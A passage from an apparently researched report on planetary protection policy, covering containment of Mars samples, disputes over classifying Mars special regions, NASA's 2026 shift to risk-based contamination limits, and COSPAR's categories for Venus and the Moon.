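| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 66 |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 20 |
| 1 in 2 | 10% | 132 |

How any life is distributed in the core matters more here than how likely life seemed beforehand. A few subsamples are enough if microbes would be spread throughout the core, but if they would be confined to one crack, *d* is small and the testing may use up much of the rock. At 0.1 g each, 132 subsamples would consume 13 g, more than some of Perseverance's samples weigh. The protocol therefore begins by measuring variation.

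The formula also assumes that each subsample gives an independent chance of detection. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Martian life, if it exists, is of a kind the instruments cannot detect. Then no amount of testing with those instruments can reduce a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 below about 1 in 100,000, because every test would miss that kind of life. Using several different kinds of instrument helps with this.

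Agencies will also have to choose the starting probability, and they have no more data for it than they had for the old probability of growth on Mars. McDonnell and colleagues consider living organisms unlikely in Perseverance's samples because the surface is cold, dry, oxidising and exposed to radiation. That is a good reason to choose a low number, but it is not enough to determine which one. The Bayesian method at least requires people to write the number down, so others can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

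### Why BSL-4 is not enough

Until this assessment is complete, the samples need a laboratory that contains them as securely as a BSL-4 laboratory contains a deadly virus and keeps them cleaner than BSL-4 work requires.

Containing a Martian sample and keeping it clean require opposite air pressures. Air flows from high pressure to low, so a containment laboratory keeps its cabinets at lower pressure than the room. If a glove tears, air leaks in and the microbes stay inside. A cleanroom for space rocks or computer chips is kept at higher pressure than its surroundings, so a leak blows clean air out and keeps dust away. An ordinary high-containment cabinet would contain a Martian sample, but any leak would expose the sample to Earth microbes and organic vapours in the room air.

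A double-walled isolator avoids this problem by filling the gap between two walls with clean gas. In an example from Vrublevskis (2016), a presentation for a European study of sample laboratories, the samples are kept at 100 pascals below the reference pressure and the gap at 50 pascals above it, differences of around a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Clean gas flows towards the samples if the inner wall leaks and into the room if the outer wall leaks. As long as the gap keeps its pressure, neither leak lets Martian dust out or room air in. The double wall is needed only around joints and openings, which makes the isolator easier to build.

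A team at the University of Leicester has built a working model of an isolator for samples returned from Mars. The team's 2026 paper, whose abstract Cowing (2026) reproduces in *Isolator/Glovebox Technical Challenges For The Curation Of Samples Returned From Mars*, proposes putting such an isolator inside a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory. The isolator would have to match or exceed a Class III biosafety cabinet, the gastight type used for the most dangerous microbes. John Holt, who leads the work, says in Space Park Leicester's *Leicester experts investigate ways scientists can safely collect extra-terrestrial samples* that very small samples are an interesting challenge because the isolator has to handle anything from a rock core to a dust particle.

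The next version, a €5 million project, has passed ESA's review of its requirements and moved into design, according to Universe Today's *Space Park Leicester and the ESA are Building a Lab*. A robotic arm will move samples through inert gas to a microscope and a spectrometer, and the team plans to rehearse the whole process with imitation Martian rock. This is progress on the hardest piece of equipment, but the laboratory around it would also have to receive the capsule, take it apart, and collect the gas, dust and rock.

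### How small a particle?

Designers also need to know the smallest particle they must contain. Planners had been working with 0.2 micrometres (µm), roughly the size of the smallest free-living bacteria then known. In 2012, a study group of the European Science Foundation, an association of research organisations, recommended that the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle of 0.01 µm or larger be below 1 in a million. If that proved impractical, the group would accept the release of a particle of up to 0.05 µm, but nothing larger under any circumstances.

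The group chose a size this small because of viruses and gene transfer agents, which are virus-like particles that carry genes from one bacterium to another. Some of these are only about 0.03 µm across. A Martian version would have to be compatible with Earth life to have any effect here, which is one reason the group was prepared to tolerate the smallest particles.

People disagree about whether a laboratory can meet this limit. Sceptics point out that high-containment laboratories rely on HEPA filters, which manufacturers typically rate as stopping 99.97% of particles at 0.3 µm. Those particles are six times larger than the 0.05 µm limit, and some still get through.

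The size objection is weaker than it looks because a HEPA filter usually catches 0.05 µm particles better than those between 0.1 and 0.3 µm, which are the hardest to stop. Very small particles move randomly in the air and hit the filter's fibres.

The remaining 0.03% is a better objection, but engineers can put filters in series. If work on a sample releases a million particles of the size hardest to filter, one filter would let through about 300. The expected number falls to 0.09 with two filters, 0.00003 with three, and well below 0.000001 with four.

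In theory, the air filters can meet the limit. Proving that a whole building meets it is much harder, because the calculation assumes that filters fail independently and that no air bypasses them. It also leaves out torn gloves and other accidents like those during the Apollo quarantine. No test can directly demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in a million for such accidents, so a designer has to argue for it from the reliability of each part.

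### The proposal to use the Moon

Some scientists doubt that any laboratory on Earth is good enough. Frederick Moxley, who runs a consultancy on strategic threats, and Anthony Ricciardi, who studies invasive species at McGill University, want NASA to include a quarantine facility in its planned Moon base. Moxley and Ricciardi (2026) argue in the journal *Ambio* that microbes often adapt quickly to extreme new conditions, so nobody should assume a Martian organism would die on Earth. The Moon is close and isolated, and it has no apparent biosphere for an escaped organism to invade.

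McGill University's *NASA should build a biocontainment facility on the moon to protect Earth* (2026) argues that no facility on Earth can guarantee containment. Robots would do most of the handling at the proposed lunar facility. *Should we store Mars samples on the moon* reports that the proposal covers everything collected from "the moon, Mars, or beyond". It would therefore apply even to lunar rocks, which COSPAR has long let scientists bring to Earth without containment.

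The proposal fits badly with COSPAR's policy, which treats the Earth, the Moon and artificial objects orbiting either of them as one environment. Under that policy, a mission that takes Martian rock to the Moon is a restricted return. It needs the same seals as a return to Earth, has to break the chain of contact in the same way, and must not crash on the Moon. *Utilizing Martian samples for future planetary exploration* quotes a NASA definition with the same boundary, in which the agency aims to prevent harmful contamination of the "Earth–Moon system". COSPAR's definition would also rule out special treatment for a quarantine station in Earth orbit, which NASA studied decades ago.

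None of this forbids a lunar laboratory, but a leak there could interrupt the free travel between Earth and the Moon that COSPAR's boundary is meant to protect. Astronauts living nearby might need quarantine before going home, and their spacecraft could carry the contamination. The Moon would work as a barrier only if that travel stopped, which would be hard with a permanently staffed base.

Landing on the Moon is also harder than landing on Earth. The Moon has no air to slow a capsule, so the spacecraft needs working engines all the way down, whereas a capsule built for a hard landing on Earth needs none. But a crash on the Moon would spread material over ground where probably nothing could grow, so the lunar option reduces the worst case if the main fear is an organism that multiplies out of control. It also requires a second launch and landing for every sample, and a laboratory that nobody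 knows how to build or repair on the Moon.

Spry, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, expects the receiving facility to be on Earth, with BSL-4 capability and added measures to keep samples pristine. For the next decade, this is more practical than using a lunar base, since the laboratory equipment already exists as a prototype and no lunar base has been built.

### Mars missions in December 2026

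The joint NASA–ESA campaign came closest to putting all these duties into practice. McCubbin, Farley and colleagues (2025), in *Mars Sample Return*, describe it as the first return of samples from a habitable world, with plans running from collection in Jezero Crater to curation on Earth. Only the collection has happened. David (2026), in *NASA kick-starts a fresh push to bring Mars samples home*, reports that one estimate put the cost at about $11 billion, with the samples arriving in 2040. A later review found that NASA could return them for about $8 billion, as early as 2035. Anderson (2026), in *Mars Sample Return*, writes that rising costs and the long schedule led to the plan's cancellation.

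On 9 November 2026, Tiffany Morgan, director of NASA's Mars Exploration Program, presented a new study called the Perseverance Sample Retrieval Architecture. Its team will start work in January 2027 and deliver a final report in the winter of 2027–2028. The team will review the proposed requirements, lessons from earlier plans, current capabilities and ways to buy the necessary services, then recommend how to return the samples to Earth.

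The study is not a mission, and the samples would still be a restricted return whoever fetched them, including a company working for NASA. Perseverance's outbound cleaning is already done, but any new lander sent to collect the tubes would have to meet the Category IVb limits itself. The study team could save money by simplifying the rockets or the landing, but it has less freedom to simplify containment, which may be why the earlier designs are still worth reviewing.

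China may be the first to return samples from Mars. Its Tianwen-3 mission is due to launch in 2028 and return in 2031. Under the plans that Hou Zengqian and colleagues described in *Nature Astronomy* in 2025, the mission would collect at least 500 g of material, some of it with a drill that reaches about 2 metres down. A dedicated laboratory in China would isolate the samples and assess their biological risk before other scientists received any.

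The drill makes containment more important because radiation and oxidants are weaker a couple of metres underground, and they are among the main reasons to think Perseverance's samples contain nothing alive. The weaker radiation and oxidants also make a deep sample scientifically attractive.

China's plans match COSPAR's requirements in outline, but China has published far less than NASA and ESA did about how it will seal the container in orbit, verify the seal, or decide whether to abandon the sample. China also has little time to get its laboratory ready. In 1997, the National Academies advised that a receiving facility be operating at least two years before launch, which for a 2028 mission means by the end of 2026.

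Other countries have little formal influence over these choices. Chinese space organisations have members on COSPAR's Panel, and China is a party to the Outer Space Treaty, but no outside body can inspect the spacecraft or order it to stay away from the Earth. *A Proposal To Make Mars Sample Return A Collaborative NASA, ESA*, whose abstract appears in Cowing (2026), argues for a joint mission by the American, European and Chinese agencies, mainly on scientific grounds. A joint mission would also let the partners check each other's seals. However, it would be difficult to arrange because American law has barred NASA since 2011 from working directly with China without special clearance.

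## Disputes over how Mars missions are classified (2002–2026)

A Mars lander's subcategory depends partly on whether Earth microbes could grow at its destination, which nobody knows for certain. Since 2002, scientists have argued about which parts of Mars need the strictest rules, and whether those rules protect the search for life or prevent it. In 2026, NASA and COSPAR's Panel both moved towards letting some missions calculate their risk of contaminating Mars instead of meeting fixed spore limits.

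### Special regions

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, NASA's Mars Global Surveyor orbiter photographed gullies that suggested liquid water might have flowed on Mars recently. According to the National Academies' *Review of the MEPAG Report on Mars Special Regions* (2015), this meant that some parts of the planet might suit life better than others. COSPAR responded in 2002 by defining special regions and creating Category IVc for missions to them. Its examples of special regions were ground deep enough for liquid water to be probable, the polar caps, and areas of hydrothermal activity.

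The National Research Council doubted that the available data were good enough to distinguish special regions from the rest of Mars. In 2006 it recommended that NASA treat every landing site as special until better measurements existed, which would have meant Viking-level sterilisation for every lander. In response, NASA asked the Mars Exploration Program Analysis Group (MEPAG), a forum of Mars scientists, for a quantitative definition. A COSPAR meeting in 2007 sided with MEPAG and concluded that the data were good enough to distinguish special regions from ordinary ones.

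The definition uses temperature and water activity, which measures how much of the water in a material is available to living things. Pure water has a water activity of 1, and honey has about 0.6. A place can support growth only if it is warm enough and wet enough at the same time, which is rare on Mars because the ground is usually driest when it is warmest.

Doran and Olson-Francis list the changes to the limits in *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment*. For each review, the reviewers started from the most extreme conditions in which they accepted that Earth microbes could replicate, then added a safety margin.

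| Review | Coldest accepted replication | Temperature limit | Driest accepted replication | Water activity limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEPAG, 2006 | −15 °C | −20 °C | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| COSPAR meeting of 2007 | −15 °C | −25 °C | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| MEPAG, 2014 | −18 °C | −23 °C | 0.605 | 0.5 |
| National Academies and European Science Foundation, 2015 | −18 °C | −25 °C | 0.605 | 0.5 |
| COSPAR meeting of 2015 | −18 °C | −28 °C | 0.605 | 0.5 |

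The temperature limit fell from −20 °C in 2006 to −28 °C in 2015. Only 3 of those 8 degrees came from new biological findings, and the other 5 came from doubling the safety margin. Widening the margin is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it makes the current limit partly a choice about how cautious to be.

The water activity limit has stayed at 0.5, although its margin has shrunk. The lowest water activity known to allow replication fell to 0.585 in 2017, and a theoretical study in 2023 put the lower limit for building new cell material at 0.540. Doran and Olson-Francis also point to a 2026 experiment in which microbes in imitation Martian soil accumulated DNA at a water activity of 0.34, which is consistent with replication. An increase in DNA is weaker evidence than a count of dividing cells, so COSPAR has good reason to wait for a second experiment. If the result is confirmed,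 the 0.5 limit is too high. The practical effect might still be small because, according to the experimenters, present-day Mars never has enough warmth and water activity at the same time.

Orbiters cannot measure either condition at the scale of a microbe. The 2015 review discussed pockets of habitable ground too small to detect, and microbes that survive better in communities than alone. MEPAG's 2014 group partly addressed this problem by defining "uncertain regions", places that might meet both conditions but scientists had studied only from a distance. Missions had to treat them as special regions until someone showed otherwise.

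### Dark streaks that changed meaning

The best-known uncertain regions are recurring slope lineae, narrow dark streaks on steep Martian slopes. Alfred McEwen and colleagues described them in 2011 from orbital photographs. The streaks appear and lengthen in the warm season, fade when it gets colder, and come back the next year. Salty water seeping downhill would explain this pattern well, so MEPAG's 2014 group classified them as uncertain.

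The case for water seemed to get stronger in 2015, when Lujendra Ojha and colleagues reported signs of hydrated salts at four sites where the streaks were at their most extensive. NASA announced the result as evidence of flowing water.

Two later studies weakened the case that water formed the streaks. In 2017 Colin Dundas and colleagues measured 151 streaks at 10 sites and found nearly all of them on slopes steeper than 27 degrees. Dry sand slides at about that angle, whereas seeping water should also run onto gentler ground. In 2018 Ellen Leask and colleagues found that an error in processing the orbiter's data could produce a false signature of the salts. Most of the evidence now favours dry sand, though small amounts of water might still play a part.

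A mission team planning to visit a streak would therefore have received different scientific advice about the same slope in 2010, 2015 and 2018. The rules change more slowly. COSPAR's 2026 policy does not list special features itself but refers readers to reports from 2006, 2010 and 2014, which all predate the evidence for dry sand. It is also easier to place a site under the strict rules than to remove it, because a suggestive photograph is enough to make a site uncertain, while clearing it may require measurements on the ground. A rover making those measurements has to be very clean because the site is still officially uncertain.

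### Curiosity's change of category

NASA faced this problem with Curiosity, the rover it launched on 26 November 2011. The original plan required sterile drill bits and wheels so that the rover could explore water or ice if the chance arose (Los Angeles Times, 2012). That plan matches the Category IVc requirements for a rover that drives into a special region.

The drill bits were supposed to travel in a sealed, sterile box. Engineers worried that a rough landing could damage the mechanism that loads the bits into the drill, so they opened the box and mounted one themselves. WFSU's *Mars Rover May Be Contaminated with Earth Microbes* (2012) reports that they did this in a standard cleanroom several months before launch. The bits also missed a final cleaning step.

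Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, should have known about this beforehand. Scientific American's *NASA's Mars Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup* quotes her as saying that she learned of it "very late in the game". According to the Los Angeles Times, on 1 November she had the mission reclassified so that the rover could touch the Martian surface only where there was no water or ice. The National Academies' 2021 report on spore limits lists Curiosity in Category IVa, the least strict of the three subcategories for landers.

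NASA's Dave Lavery gave a different reason for the change in *can we keep earths germs out of space* (2012). He said the original category became "a little bit of overkill" once NASA had chosen Gale Crater, a dry site, for the landing. The article gives the original category as IVa and calls it the strictest, which must be a mistake, since the mission ended up in IVa. The two explanations are compatible, since the opened box made a lower category necessary and the dry site made it acceptable.

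The incident probably did little harm to Mars or to Curiosity's own research. Conley told Science Friday that it broke the agency's procedures but was unlikely to affect the mission's science. The rover was also much cleaner than its new category required. James Benardini and colleagues reported in 2014 that the whole spacecraft carried about 278,000 spores at launch, against a limit of 500,000, and that the exposed surfaces of the landed hardware carried about 56,000, against a limit of 300,000. It is more worrying that the engineers departed from the plan first and the category was changed afterwards to fit the hardware. With a different landing site, NASA might have had to choose between delaying the launch and breaking its own rules.

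The lower category mattered again in 2016, after scientists spotted possible slope lineae, streaks that might have held liquid water, on the mountain that Curiosity was about to climb. Alexandra Witze reported in *Nature* that the rover would probably pass within a few kilometres of one. Curiosity could photograph the streaks from a distance, but the rules did not allow it to touch them, so NASA could not use the rover's laboratory there.

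### Do the rules protect the search for life or prevent it?

Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch had already argued in *The Overprotection of Mars* (2013) that such restrictions made it too expensive to look for life in the places most likely to have it, and that they probably came too late anyway. Meteorites have carried rock from Earth to Mars for billions of years, and spacecraft have carried microbes there since the 1970s. Fairén and Schulze-Makuch therefore argued that Earth life is probably already on Mars if it can thrive there, and that there is little to protect Mars from if it cannot.

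Conley and John Rummel, her predecessor at NASA, replied that same year in *Appropriate Protection of Mars*. They defended the rules mainly as a way to protect research from false detections.

The argument about meteorites does not account for differences between places on Mars. Microbes might be able to grow in a few salty pockets that no meteorite or spacecraft has delivered a living microbe to. Even if ancient microbes did reach Mars, new ones could still interfere with experiments. If Martian life descends from microbes that crossed between the planets long ago, it would resemble Earth life, making fresh contamination even harder to recognise.

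In 2017 Fairén, Schulze-Makuch and two colleagues put more weight on timing in *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late*. Astronauts will bring far more microbes than any robot and cannot be sterilised, so the researchers wanted robots to explore special regions soon, without the most expensive cleaning. They also thought genetic sequencing could by then tell Earth microbes from Martian ones.

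Rummel and Conley answered in *Four Fallacies and an Oversight*. COSPAR does not ban missions from special regions, and a sufficiently clean robot can visit one now. They see the expected arrival of astronauts as a reason to send clean robots first, because nobody can remove contamination once it has spread.

Sequencing helps, but less than Fairén and his colleagues hoped. An exact match with the inventory of cleanroom microbes would be strong evidence of contamination. A microbe that matches nothing in the inventory is harder to interpret, because scientists have not sequenced most of Earth's microbes and the microbe might have come from another country's lander. Sequencing also cannot undo damage if Earth microbes multiply in a special region and alter its chemistry.

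Both sides want robots to look for life before people arrive, but they disagree, mainly about how clean those robots have to be. Rummel and Conley have the better argument about cleaning because a delayed mission can fly later, while contamination may be permanent. But their argument depends on Mars staying fairly clean in the meantime. If astronauts land before a sufficiently clean robot reaches a special region, the delay will also have caused a permanent loss, which Fairén and his colleagues are right to count against strict rules.

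### The review board's map and the National Academies' answer

In 2019 a NASA review board led by the planetary scientist Alan Stern proposed different rules for different parts of Mars. The board thought NASA could move much of the Martian surface from Category IV to Category II, so that a lander there would need documents but no spore count. It also suggested creating "high priority astrobiology zones" in the places most likely to hold signs of life, and "human exploration zones" where NASA would accept the contamination that astronauts bring.

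The proposal would appeal to companies that want to land on Mars without building a sterilisation programme. Its weakness is that wind can carry microbes across the zone boundaries. Most exposed microbes would die on the way, but some might survive in the shade of a dust grain. A Category II zone is safe only if very few living microbes can get from it to a place where they could grow.

The National Academies assessed the board's report in 2020. They supported modernising the rules, but wanted more scientific work before NASA reclassified large areas, and independent advice for the agency while it did so.

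Their 2021 report on spore limits went further towards the board's position. Astrobiology's *Less Restrictive 'Bioburden' Rules Would Make Some Mars Missions Simpler* summarises its conclusions. Ultraviolet light on the Martian surface would kill most Earth organisms within one or two Martian days, so missions that stay on the surface could visit much of the planet without stringent sterilisation. Missions that dig up to 1 metre down might do the same where there is little or no ice. Amanda Hendrix, who co-chaired the committee, suggested tailoring risk management to each mission while "remaining careful about access to potential habitable zones".

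This case is stronger than the board's because it includes a mechanism that kills microbes and identifies where that mechanism fails. Dormant spores in shaded joints or under dust are still a problem, since they might survive long enough to reach somewhere more habitable. COSPAR's Panel began its own review of the evidence in 2021. Cowing (2025), in *The COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy For Robotic Missions To Mars*, reproduces the abstract of the resulting paper, which links the renewed debate to new science, smaller space agencies, commercial plans and crewed missions. COSPAR nevertheless kept the fixed spore limits in its 2024 and 2026 editions.

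### Why NASA wants to calculate the risk

At the Panel's meeting in Athens in January 2026, NASA's planetary protection officer and two colleagues argued that fixed limits do not suit the missions NASA is now considering. Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026) list three such kinds of mission in *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework*: robotic missions with more than 1,500 square metres of spacecraft surface, crewed missions, and missions that use Martian resources.

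A large spacecraft can meet COSPAR's maximum average of 300 spores per square metre and still exceed the total limit of 300,000. At that average, a lander with 1,500 square metres of surface would carry 450,000 spores. To meet the total limit, it would need a third fewer spores per square metre than a small lander is allowed, even if it was no more likely to contaminate anything that mattered.

Astronauts are a harder problem because each carries tens of trillions of bacteria. COSPAR accepts in its policy that a crew cannot do everything inside sealed systems, but it also warns against relaxing planetary protection goals for human missions. Benardini and colleagues could trace the rule for a robot from the treaty to a specific task, such as baking a rover's wiring at 150 °C for 25 hours, but for a crew, every step after the general objective was still "TBD".

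Their alternative is to revive the Viking-era calculation of the probability of contamination. A team using it would get credit for factors a spore count doesn't measure, such as a strong hull or a landing site far from ice.

The method still requires an estimate of the probability of growth, the weakness that led NASA to abandon it in the 1980s. Benardini and colleagues want to replace the old guesses with separate models of the planet, the microbes and the hardware. NASA already does something similar for Europa Clipper, its mission to one of Jupiter's moons. Sixty years of Martian weather and surface data should make some estimates much better than Viking's, but will help less with predicting how often a stray microbe would find a tiny, undetected habitable pocket.

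NASA also had practical reasons to hurry. In March 2026, the National Academies' *Committee on Planetary Protection Concluding Session* (2026) listed two new robotic missions that NASA planned, one with nuclear propulsion and another that would deploy helicopters on Mars. The committee had noted in December 2025 that a recent report recommended changes to the policy for crewed missions, including "human exploration zones", so the review board's idea was back under discussion.

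### M-FORCE and the September directive

In August 2026, NASA announced a team to update the estimates. Cowing (2026) reports in *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* that the team would cover Category III orbiters and Category IVa landers, but not missions that look for living organisms or enter special regions. It was to reassess the probabilities that microbes escape, survive and grow on Mars, and check how effective the cleaning methods inherited from Viking are.

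Cowing (2026), in *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*, lists eight outside members of the team, including microbiologists, a planetary scientist and a law professor, along with a NASA steering committee. The team met in Cleveland and, as of 26 October, expected to give its findings to NASA's administrator within weeks. NASA plans to publish the findings after approving them. Readers could judge the findings' independence more easily if NASA also published the team's original version.

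On 29 September, without waiting for the team, Administrator Jared Isaacman ordered NASA to "immediately initiate a return" to a limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission. He also asked for recommendations on the wider overhaul by December. NASA's procedural requirements for robotic missions had reached their expiry date five days earlier, so the agency already had to renew or replace them.

Isaacman's directive, which Cowing published in full, describes this limit as the original one from the 1960s. The number matches COSPAR's 1964 limit for landers, but the new limit is much easier to meet. The 1964 limit was a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a single viable organism. The directive counts only exposure to organisms that could "survive and proliferate", so a lander covered in microbes could pass if its team showed that the microbes would almost certainly die.

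For example, a lander with 300,000 spores would meet the new limit if each spore had less than a 1 in 3 billion chance of getting out, surviving and multiplying, which might be achievable on dry, sunlit ground. On a lander with 30 spores, each could have a chance of up to 1 in 300,000. The main scientific argument for this approach is that a careful calculation could require more cleaning near a special region and less elsewhere.

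After setting the limit, Isaacman writes in the directive that the objective is to "further reduce this threshold", which is ambiguous. Taken literally, this means a lower permitted probability, perhaps 1 in 100,000, and therefore stricter protection. Blizovsky reads it this way. But elsewhere in the directive Isaacman criticises rules that became "more conservative" over time and promises faster exploration, so he may have meant reducing the burden, which would require a higher permitted probability. NASA will have to settle which he meant in its recommendations.

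The exemption for missions that are "actively searching for evidence of life in target regions" is clearer but leaves a gap. COSPAR puts any lander that enters a special region in Category IVc, while the directive's exemption depends on whether the mission is looking for life. A commercial lander drilling for ice to make fuel would not be, so it might come under the probability limit even in a place where Earth microbes could grow. A calculation done honestly should still require a very clean drill there, since the probability of growth would be high, but much would depend on who checked it.

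Isaacman also argues that the original 50-year period for protecting Mars is about to end. COSPAR's first fixed period was only 20 years, and its current 50 years start again with each launch. A lander launched in 2028 would therefore have to protect Mars until 2078. Doran and Olson-Francis note that the planners of the 1960s expected about 100 missions during the original period. By their count, space agencies have attempted just over 60, and only 10 of those missions have made soft landings. If the period was meant to last until scientists had explored Mars properly, it is too early to call it over. They do ask whether COSPAR should revise the 50 years, but only as a matter for discussion.

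### COSPAR's second route

The Panel endorsed its second route for Mars missions on the same day as Isaacman's directive, after a year of consultation. According to COSPAR's announcement, which Cowing reproduces, a team that chose to model its risk would have to show that the probability of contamination during the 50-year period is no more than 1 in 10,000.

NASA and the Panel chose the same number, but the Panel would still let any team use the fixed limits, while Isaacman wants NASA as a whole to move away from them, except for missions looking for life. The Panel's approach helps smaller space agencies. A new agency can learn to count spores, but it may not have the experts or data to model Martian winds, spacecraft reliability and microbial survival.

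Both proposals limit the risk from each mission but not the total risk. COSPAR's default limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating a planet during the whole period of biological exploration. Ten missions at the full allowance of 1 in 10,000 would together reach about that level, and a hundred would bring the chance to about 1%. In the 1960s COSPAR avoided this problem by dividing a total allowance among countries. A similar system would be hard to negotiate today, but without one, a company could send a fleet of landers that each met the limit but together posed a substantial risk.

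A calculated risk is also harder to check than a spore count, because an inspector can swab a spacecraft again but cannot repeat a million landings. Blizovsky points out that a model's value depends on its assumptions and on how people test them. COSPAR could reduce the problem by asking teams to publish their models and use the same values for shared quantities, such as the probability of growth. For missions to icy moons, Benardini and colleagues already divide the work between the mission team, which estimates what its hardware will do, and NASA's scientists, who estimate what happens to microbes after they reach the surface. Dividing the work this way for Mars missions would stop a team from choosing a convenient number for the part of the calculation it knows least about.

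As of early December 2026, COSPAR does not seem to have published its Bureau's decision on the proposal, and NASA does not seem to have published its recommendations.

### New evidence about spores and gut bacteria

Two studies that appeared in late 2026 are relevant to these decisions, and they point in different directions.

Cowing (2026), in *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface*, reproduces the abstract of a modelling study about false positives. The researchers supposed that a landing threw 100 living spores 100 metres into the air and calculated the chance that a later sample of about 2 square centimetres would contain one.

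| Wind | Distance from the landing | Chance of finding a spore in one sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Within 10 m | Up to about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 m/s | 20 m | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 m/s | 500 m | 1 in 20 million |
| 10 m/s | 7,000 m | Up to about 1 in a billion |

The model overstates the risk because it assumes that every spore stays alive until someone collects it. Its low risk estimates are therefore more convincing, and they support looser limits for landers whose main danger is that their spores could mislead scientists on a later mission.

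If a lander released 300,000 spores instead of 100, in the same pattern, the chances would be about 3,000 times higher, and a sample from within 10 metres could easily contain a spore. At 500 metres in a light wind, the chance would still be about 1 in 7,000. This is an extreme case, because most spores would stay on the spacecraft, but it suggests that a life-detection mission should avoid sampling right next to a dirty lander. The study does not address growth. A spore that lands in a habitable pocket could multiply, and its descendants would be much easier to find than the original.

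The other study gives reason for more caution, especially about crewed missions. *Beyond Extremophiles* (Cowing, 2026) reports experiments that exposed three common gut bacteria, *Enterococcus faecalis*, *Serratia liquefaciens* and *Escherichia coli*, to low pressure, an atmosphere rich in carbon dioxide, and perchlorate, a toxic salt in Martian soil. The combined stresses mostly had a smaller effect than their separate effects would suggest. *E. faecalis* coped best, and it responded with stress defences that many bacteria share, so tolerance of these conditions is not limited to organisms from extreme environments.

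These results do not show that gut bacteria could live on the Martian surface. The abstract does not mention ultraviolet light, severe cold or dryness, which are the main reasons to expect them to die there. Conditions inside a leaking habitat, or in soil that a crew has warmed and dampened, would be closer to those in the experiment.

The study also exposes a weakness in the current spore limits. NASA's standard heat test counts hardy spores, which none of these three species forms, so a spacecraft could pass with many of these bacteria on board. This has mattered little so far because planners assumed that hardy spores were the main threat. If ordinary human bacteria can also persist, fixed spore limits and calculations based on spore counts will both miss part of the risk. This weakness is a reason for M-FORCE's review, but the study is also a reason not to relax the rules too quickly.

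### What would change for Mars missions

The proposals would affect Category IVa landers most. Their teams could offset a higher spore count with a dry landing site or hardware that keeps microbes inside. Orbiter teams can already choose between limiting the chance of impact and limiting spores, so they would gain less, although a better model might let them fly lower.

Life-detection missions would keep their strict requirements under Isaacman's directive, but COSPAR's position on them could still change. Doran and Olson-Francis mention a possible proposal to remove the special category for life detection, but stress that the Panel had not agreed on it. The argument for removing it is that a team looking for life will clean its instruments anyway to protect its results. The argument against is that a team short of time or money may be tempted to cut corners, as Curiosity's engineers were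 with the drill.

The rules for restricted return do not change directly. COSPAR's 2026 policy keeps all samples from Mars in the restricted subclass, and the new limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to contamination of Mars, not of the Earth. M-FORCE has no mandate to examine returned samples. However, Isaacman asked for a review of requirements across all the bodies NASA explores, which is broad enough to include returned samples. Benardini and colleagues also want a risk-based framework for protecting the Earth, and their list of future needs includes a way for returning crews to break the chain of contact with Mars.

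Looser rules for outbound missions could still affect sample returns indirectly, because every extra Earth microbe on Mars makes a false positive slightly more likely. The lander that collects Perseverance's tubes would have to meet COSPAR's Category IVb limits, but it might only pick up sealed tubes and have no instruments to look for life. NASA will have to decide whether such a lander is "actively searching for evidence of life". If NASA decides it is not, its own rules could allow a dirtier spacecraft than COSPAR's do, on the mission where contamination from Earth would do the most damage.

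## Reclassifying the Moon, Venus, the Martian moons and icy worlds (2006–2026)

While scientists argued about Mars, COSPAR kept Venus in its existing category after a review, relaxed the rules for most of the Moon, allowed samples from Phobos to return to Earth without containment, and gave icy bodies in the outer solar system a stricter starting category.

### Venus

Venus may once have had oceans, which makes it interesting for studying how life's chemistry begins. It was already in Category II when NASA asked the National Research Council to review its classification, and the Council's 2006 report recommended no change. The surface, at about 460 °C, would destroy any known organism. The clouds about 50 km up have temperatures and pressures much like Earth's, but their droplets are mostly sulphuric acid. The Council saw no significant risk that Earth microbes would grow in either place,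 or that Venusian samples would endanger Earth.

In September 2020 Jane Greaves and colleagues reported about 20 parts per billion of phosphine in the clouds of Venus. On Earth this gas comes mainly from microbes and industry, and the team could not find a non-biological process that would make so much of it there. Another group soon showed that the team's data processing could produce a false signal, and a third argued that the signal came from sulphur dioxide. After the observatory corrected its data, Greaves's team lowered its estimate to a few parts per billion. Astronomers still disagree about whether Venus has any phosphine.

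COSPAR's Panel could classify Venus without settling this, because forward contamination depends on what Earth organisms can tolerate. In 2021 John Hallsworth and colleagues calculated that the water activity in the clouds is at most 0.004, while COSPAR's minimum for replication is 0.5, 125 times higher. The Panel published its own review in 2023, which Coustenis and colleagues summarise as finding the clouds orders of magnitude drier and more acidic than any known Earth organism can survive. Venus stayed in Category II, and missions there need no extra protection measures.

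This is strong evidence that Earth microbes would not spread on Venus. It is weaker support for COSPAR's other ruling, that bringing samples back from Venus is an unrestricted return, because other organisms might live in the clouds even if no Earth microbe could. A better argument for unrestricted return is that an organism adapted to concentrated acid would probably do badly on Earth. The ruling may matter in practice, since China's long-term plan for space science includes a mission to bring back samples of Venus's atmosphere.

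### The Moon

COSPAR originally put the Moon in Category I but moved it to Category II in 2008 because of growing interest in ice at the poles. Some polar craters never receive direct sunlight. These permanently shadowed regions are cold enough to keep ice for billions of years, along with organic compounds from comets and asteroids. In 2009 NASA crashed a rocket stage into one and found that water made up roughly 6% of the material by mass.

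Nothing from Earth could grow there. The concern is that exhaust or plastic from a lander could chemically contaminate the ice, and a scientist might later mistake that material for something ancient.

Under the 2008 rules, every lunar lander's team had to list the organic materials on board, even if the lander was going far from any ice. In 2019, a NASA review board led by Alan Stern proposed moving most of the Moon back to Category I and keeping the shadowed regions in Category II. NASA adopted much of this proposal in an interim directive in July 2020. The directive also kept the Apollo landing sites and other historic sites in Category II, although COSPAR's policy does not protect heritage.

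After a National Academies report on lunar ice, the COSPAR Panel issued compromise rules on 9 April 2021. The whole Moon remains in Category II, but the organic inventory required of a mission now depends on where it goes.

| Subcategory | Missions | Organic inventory |
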